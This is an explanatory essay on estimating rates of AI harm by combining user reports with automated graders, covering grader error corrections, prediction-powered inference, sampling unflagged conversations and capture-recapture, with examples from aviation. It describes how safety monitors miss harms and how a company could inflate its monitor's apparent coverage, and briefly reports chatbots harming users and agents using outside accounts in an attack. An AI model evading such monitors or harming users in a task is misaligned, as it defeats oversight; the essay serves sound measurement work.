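*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI later corrected its first announcement, adding that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. The paper argues that a dated correction is a sign of honest reporting. That seems fair, but a researcher who used only the first announcement would have undercounted the organisations involved.

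OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to Australia's parliament that they could choose whether to tell victims, and said they would welcome a law requiring it, according to Jose's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare breach. One is to "consider" mandatory reporting, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that it creates no duty yet and sets no start date. The government published the recommendations but withheld the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

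## How can the two kinds of evidence be combined?

Human reports and automated measurements can complement each other, as the records from Hugging Face and OpenAI did when investigators needed both to make sense of the attack on Hugging Face. Human reports are best for discovering kinds of harm that test designers hadn't thought of. Automated measurement can then estimate how often a known kind of harm occurs, and people can check the estimate by reading random samples of the same material.

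One ChatGPT user grieved whenever a companion chatbot reached its memory limit. Now that someone has described this harm, OpenAI could count how many users reach the limit in companion conversations each week. Its logs wouldn't show who was upset, so the company would also have to ask a random sample of those users. If 50,000 people a week reached the limit and 4% of the sample described serious distress (both figures are invented), the company would estimate that 2,000 people a week were seriously distressed.

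### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

Most harms are harder to count than memory limits, so companies use graders, which make mistakes. Researchers can correct for these by starting from the earlier formula for the rate at which a grader flags cases:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction for screening tests that solves this equation for the true rate. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

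observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

Subtracting the last part and dividing gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. It flags 90 of the harmful conversations and about 100 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so the observed rate is 0.19%, nearly twice the true rate. The formula gives 0.0009 ÷ 0.899, or 0.1%, the true rate.

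But this calculation requires an accurate figure for the specificity. If the specificity is 99.8%, the grader flags about 200 harmless conversations and 290 in total. A researcher who still believes it is 99.9% will calculate a true rate of 0.21%, more than double the correct 0.1%. A much larger error in the sensitivity matters less. If the specificity is 99.9% but the grader catches 80% of harmful conversations instead of the assumed 90%, the same calculation gives 0.09%.

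Distinguishing a grader with 99.9% specificity from one with 99.8% requires reading many conversations. In 1,000 harmless conversations, the better grader would make about one false alarm and the worse one about two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even a grader that made no false alarms in 1,000 harmless conversations could plausibly have a specificity as low as 99.7%.

*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used word lists to find messages in which users mistreat a chatbot. The list for hateful messages flagged 0.010% of messages, and a language model that audited a sample of these flags judged only 1.3% of them correct. The researchers called this category measurement noise and left it out of their interpretation.

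When flags are this rare, people can often read all of them. In the example with 190 flags, reviewers could discard the 100 false alarms and would not need to know the specificity. OpenAI's flags for encouraging delusional beliefs, for example, would come to about 36 in 700,000 replies from GPT-5.4. If a grader raises too many flags to read, reviewers can check a random sample and multiply the total number of flags by the share of the sample that is correct. They need a new sample each time, because that share falls when the harm becomes rarer, even if the grader hasn't changed.

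### Results with language-model graders

Researchers have recently tried such corrections on language models that grade other models' answers. Much of the testing uses Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. The votes reflect preference rather than safety, but researchers can still compare them with the grader's judgments.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) estimated how often people preferred each of six models. The raw scores from their grader, GPT-4.1-mini, were biased for all six. They used a random tenth of the human votes to estimate the grader's error rates, then applied the Rogan–Gladen correction, which brought the average bias close to zero. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which would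 often be too wide to distinguish two similar models.

An alternative is prediction-powered inference, which *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes as combining a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one. In its simplest form, it subtracts the grader's average error:

corrected rate = grader's rate on all cases − (grader's rate − human rate) on the labelled sample

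If a grader flags 6.5% of all conversations, but in a labelled sample it flags 6.4% where people flag 2.1%, subtracting the difference of 4.3 percentage points from 6.5% gives a corrected rate of 2.2%. PPI++, a refined version of this method, gives the grader's labels less weight when they are less informative.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. It used two graders and gave each method human labels for a tenth of the cases.

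| Method | Average width of the 90% interval | How often the interval contained the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grader score | Not comparable | From nearly always to never |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 points | Always |
| Prediction-powered inference | 35 to 44 points | Slightly more often than 90% |
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 points | About 90% |

A Rogan–Gladen interval that wide is almost useless, because Claude's win rate could be anywhere from very low to very high. The interval is so wide because the correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which was only 0.14 in three of the six combinations of grader and rival model. Dividing by 0.14 makes any error about seven times larger.

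Even PPI++ may not have helped here. A tenth of the votes came to between 41 and 49 human labels for each pair of models. By the usual formula, those labels alone would give an interval roughly 24 to 26 points wide, so such weak graders seem to have added nothing. Lee and colleagues found something similar on Chatbot Arena, where none of the seven graders they assessed would have improved on a direct estimate from the same human labels, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. Their formula implies that a grader that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right at least 85% of the time before the Rogan–Gladen correction can improve on human labels alone.

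Prediction-powered inference can misestimate the rate of rare harms because it assumes that the labelled sample contains the same share of harmful cases as the full set. Researchers often add harmful cases to the sample so that they have enough to study. Suppose 2% of real conversations are harmful and a grader with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 6.5% of them. In a labelled sample where half the cases are harmful, this grader would flag 42.5%, which is 7.5 points below the true share. Prediction-powered inference would add those 7.5 points to the 6.5% flagged in real conversations and estimate that 14% are harmful. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives 0.015 ÷ 0.75, or 2%, because its correction depends only on the grader's error rates, which Lee and colleagues assume are the same in both sets.

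That assumption can fail too, especially when researchers compare models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had graders mark two models' answers to biology questions. One grader was barely better than guessing on the first model's answers (sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09) but clearly better on the second's (0.38). A correction that used the same error rates for both models ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. Graders can also be lenient towards related models, so a company that compares its chatbot with a rival's should have people label a sample of answers from each.

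### Why people should also read unflagged conversations

People who review only the conversations an automated grader flags can't find the failures it missed. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's agent, which takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated pass/fail check found no failures in 100 conversations, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan–Gladen formula can't correct this result, because when nothing is flagged the observed rate is zero and the estimate is zero or negative, however many defects there are.

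In a larger set of 220 conversations, the grader did note a suspected bug in 125. But it could score only whether the agent understood the customer, used the brand's tone and personalised its replies, so it filed nearly all the notes under tone. These included cases where a customer mentioned a dairy allergy and then asked to confirm an order that might contain dairy. The check that decided whether a conversation passed didn't use any of these scores, so someone who saw only the pass rate would have thought the agent was working perfectly.

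Sampling unflagged cases also matters when the grader is good. Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026), in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, used a language model to label 124,757 conversations between software developers. A second program flagged 1,874 labels as likely to be wrong, and people checked those. The researchers then drew a random sample of 4,800 conversations that the model had called non-toxic and the second program had not flagged, and found that four were toxic.

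At a rate of four in 4,800, the roughly 122,000 such conversations probably included about 100 toxic ones that were still missing from the final list of 946. The researchers had therefore missed about one toxic conversation in ten, though with only four cases to go on, the share could be anywhere from 3% to 22%. The overall accuracy of their labels, which they put at 99.9%, could be that high despite these misses because nearly all the conversations were harmless.

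Reviewers need a large random sample to find rare misses. In the earlier example, the grader missed 10 harmful conversations among nearly 100,000 that it didn't flag, and a random sample of 1,000 would most likely contain none of them. Reviewers can search more efficiently by reading more of the conversations that the grader nearly flagged. They might read every conversation that scored just below the cutoff and one in 100 of the rest, then count each harmful conversation from the second group as 100. They still need the second group because the grader can score a harmful conversation far below the cutoff.

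Reviewers should judge each case before they see the machine's label. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), reviewers recorded their own judgement of each AI incident first, so that the classifier's mistakes wouldn't influence the labels used to check it. Using 1,200 incidents labelled by people, the researchers found that the classifier's share of correct labels ranged from 93% in its best category to 13% in its worst.

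Suppose instead that reviewers see the grader's label "harmless" and accept it in half the cases where it is wrong. If the grader caught 90 harmful conversations and missed 10, the reviewers would find only 5 of the misses, and the grader's sensitivity would appear to be about 95% instead of 90%. Rahman and colleagues' reviewers saw the model's label and explanation for the conversations that the second program had flagged. They changed 169 labels, but they might have changed more if they hadn't seen the model's label and explanation.

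Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, combined most of these precautions in a study of car crashes. They wanted to know how many Texas police reports mention a pregnant person, which the standard form has no box for:

1. They searched 5,018,079 reports for words such as "pregnant" and "trimester", which produced 6,840 candidates.
2. A language model read the candidates and confirmed 5,333.
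3. The same model read about 500,000 randomly chosen reports that the search had not flagged, and people checked its positive and borderline answers.
4. People who couldn't see the model's answers labelled a sample of the candidates, with extra cases where the model was unsure.
5. Rafe and Das corrected for the model's errors among the candidates only, then added an estimate of what the search had missed.

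The result was 5,467 crashes, with a range of 5,306 to 5,577. They didn't apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to all five million reports because the true rate there is so close to zero that even a tiny error in specificity would far exceed it.

This is a precise count of what police officers wrote down. But Rafe and Das used birth statistics to estimate how many pregnant drivers had been in crashes, and the reports mentioned no more than 3.1% of them in any year. Officers were far more likely to mention a pregnancy if the driver was hurt. Even an excellent grader of chat logs would have the same problem, because users don't type everything that happens to them.

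### Estimating what both sources missed

If two sources list the same kind of event, the overlap between them can show roughly how many events are missing from both. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them and check how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose an AI company's monitor finds 60 harmful events in a month, users report 30, and 12 events are on both lists. The monitor found 12 of the 30 reported events, or 40%. If it also found 40% of the events that nobody reported, then its 60 events are 40% of the total:

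estimated total = monitor's events × reported events ÷ events on both lists = 60 × 30 ÷ 12 = 150

The two lists together contain 60 + 30 − 12 = 78 different events, so an estimated 72 are on neither. Because only 12 events are on both lists, chance alone could move the estimated total anywhere from about 90 to 200.

Rafe and Das point to two assumptions that often fail. The first is that the sources are independent, so being on one list doesn't make an event more likely to be on the other. The second is that every event is equally easy to find. The lists must also cover the same kind of event in the same period, and someone has to match their entries correctly.

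Some events are usually easier to find than others. A chatbot that gives someone instructions for suicide is more likely both to set off the monitor and to prompt a complaint than one that slowly encourages a delusion. The next table shows how this affects the estimate, again with invented numbers.

| | Real events | Monitor finds | Users report | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 50 | 30 | 15 | 9 |
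| Quiet | 150 | 30 | 15 | 3 |
| Total | 200 | 60 | 30 | 12 |

The totals for the two lists are the same as before, so the estimate is still 150, but there are actually 200 events. The conspicuous events increase the overlap, which makes both sources look more thorough than they are. If the company can tell the two groups apart, it can apply the formula to each and get the correct totals of 50 and 150. Often it can't, and then it should treat the combined estimate as a minimum.

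The estimate will also be too low if the sources are linked. Comparing the AI Incident Database with the OECD's monitor, for example, would at best estimate how many harms reached the news, because both rely on news reports. The estimate can be too high if the sources cover different groups. If the automated monitor covers mainly business customers and the complaints come mainly from the public, for example, few events will be on both lists.

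Even so, a rough estimate can be much better than a raw count. Rafe and Das cite research in which a registry-based correction multiplied the police count of road casualties in France by 3.4.

### How aviation combines its sources

Airlines and regulators have long used recorded data and human reports side by side. Many airlines routinely analyse data from flight recorders to find events such as overly fast landing approaches. The recorder captures the speed whether or not the pilots noticed it or wanted to mention it, but it can't show that they were tired or had misunderstood a controller. Pilots can explain such things in a confidential report. They can also report a mistake they corrected in time, such as answering a call meant for another plane, which may leave nothing unusual in the flight data.

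Human reports work better when several groups can make them. Wei and Heim describe a study in which Dolbeer estimated that the systems of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, captured 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added information to another 7% that others had already filed. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians.

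The 91% is unusually high, and a bird collision is easier to recognise than most harms from a chatbot. People in aviation can also report incidents to a system whose purpose is to learn from them. Wei and Heim found that few systems in the nine industries they studied try both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because people won't volunteer information to an agency that may fine them for it. They suggest AI may need separate systems for the two purposes.

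CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, similarly recommends combining mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports and reports from the public. It notes that health care's reliance on voluntary reporting left incidents unreported and produced data that researchers couldn't compare. It also proposes an independent agency, like the boards that investigate transport accidents, to investigate serious AI incidents, and suggests exploring automatic collection of technical data.

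### What AI still lacks

When a pilot and an air traffic controller report the same bird strike, both can give the flight number, so their reports can be matched with each other and with the flight recorder's data. AI incidents have no equivalent identifier, and OpenAI and Hugging Face had to rely on a chance match between login credentials. Missed matches also inflate capture–recapture estimates. If the company in the earlier example recognised only 6 of the 12 shared events, its estimate would double from 150 to 300. Chatbots could give each conversation a code for users to include in complaints to the company or a regulator.

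AI also lacks consistent usage figures. Aviation regulators know how many flights there are, so they can calculate a rate per flight. OpenAI has published its total number of weekly users, but calculating a rate for harmful relationship advice would require the number of conversations about relationships, covering the same product and period as the reports.

Access for outsiders may be the hardest thing to arrange. Outsiders can test models on public chat data, but they can't sample a company's unflagged conversations or check its graders on real traffic. Even METR's researchers had only six days with OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack.

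Capture–recapture would require less access than that. The company could give a regulator the codes of the conversations its monitor had flagged, and the regulator could count how many matched the complaints it had received, without reading any of the conversations. The company would have to submit its list before seeing the complaints. Otherwise it could search its logs for the reported cases and add them, which would increase the overlap and make its monitor look better than it is.
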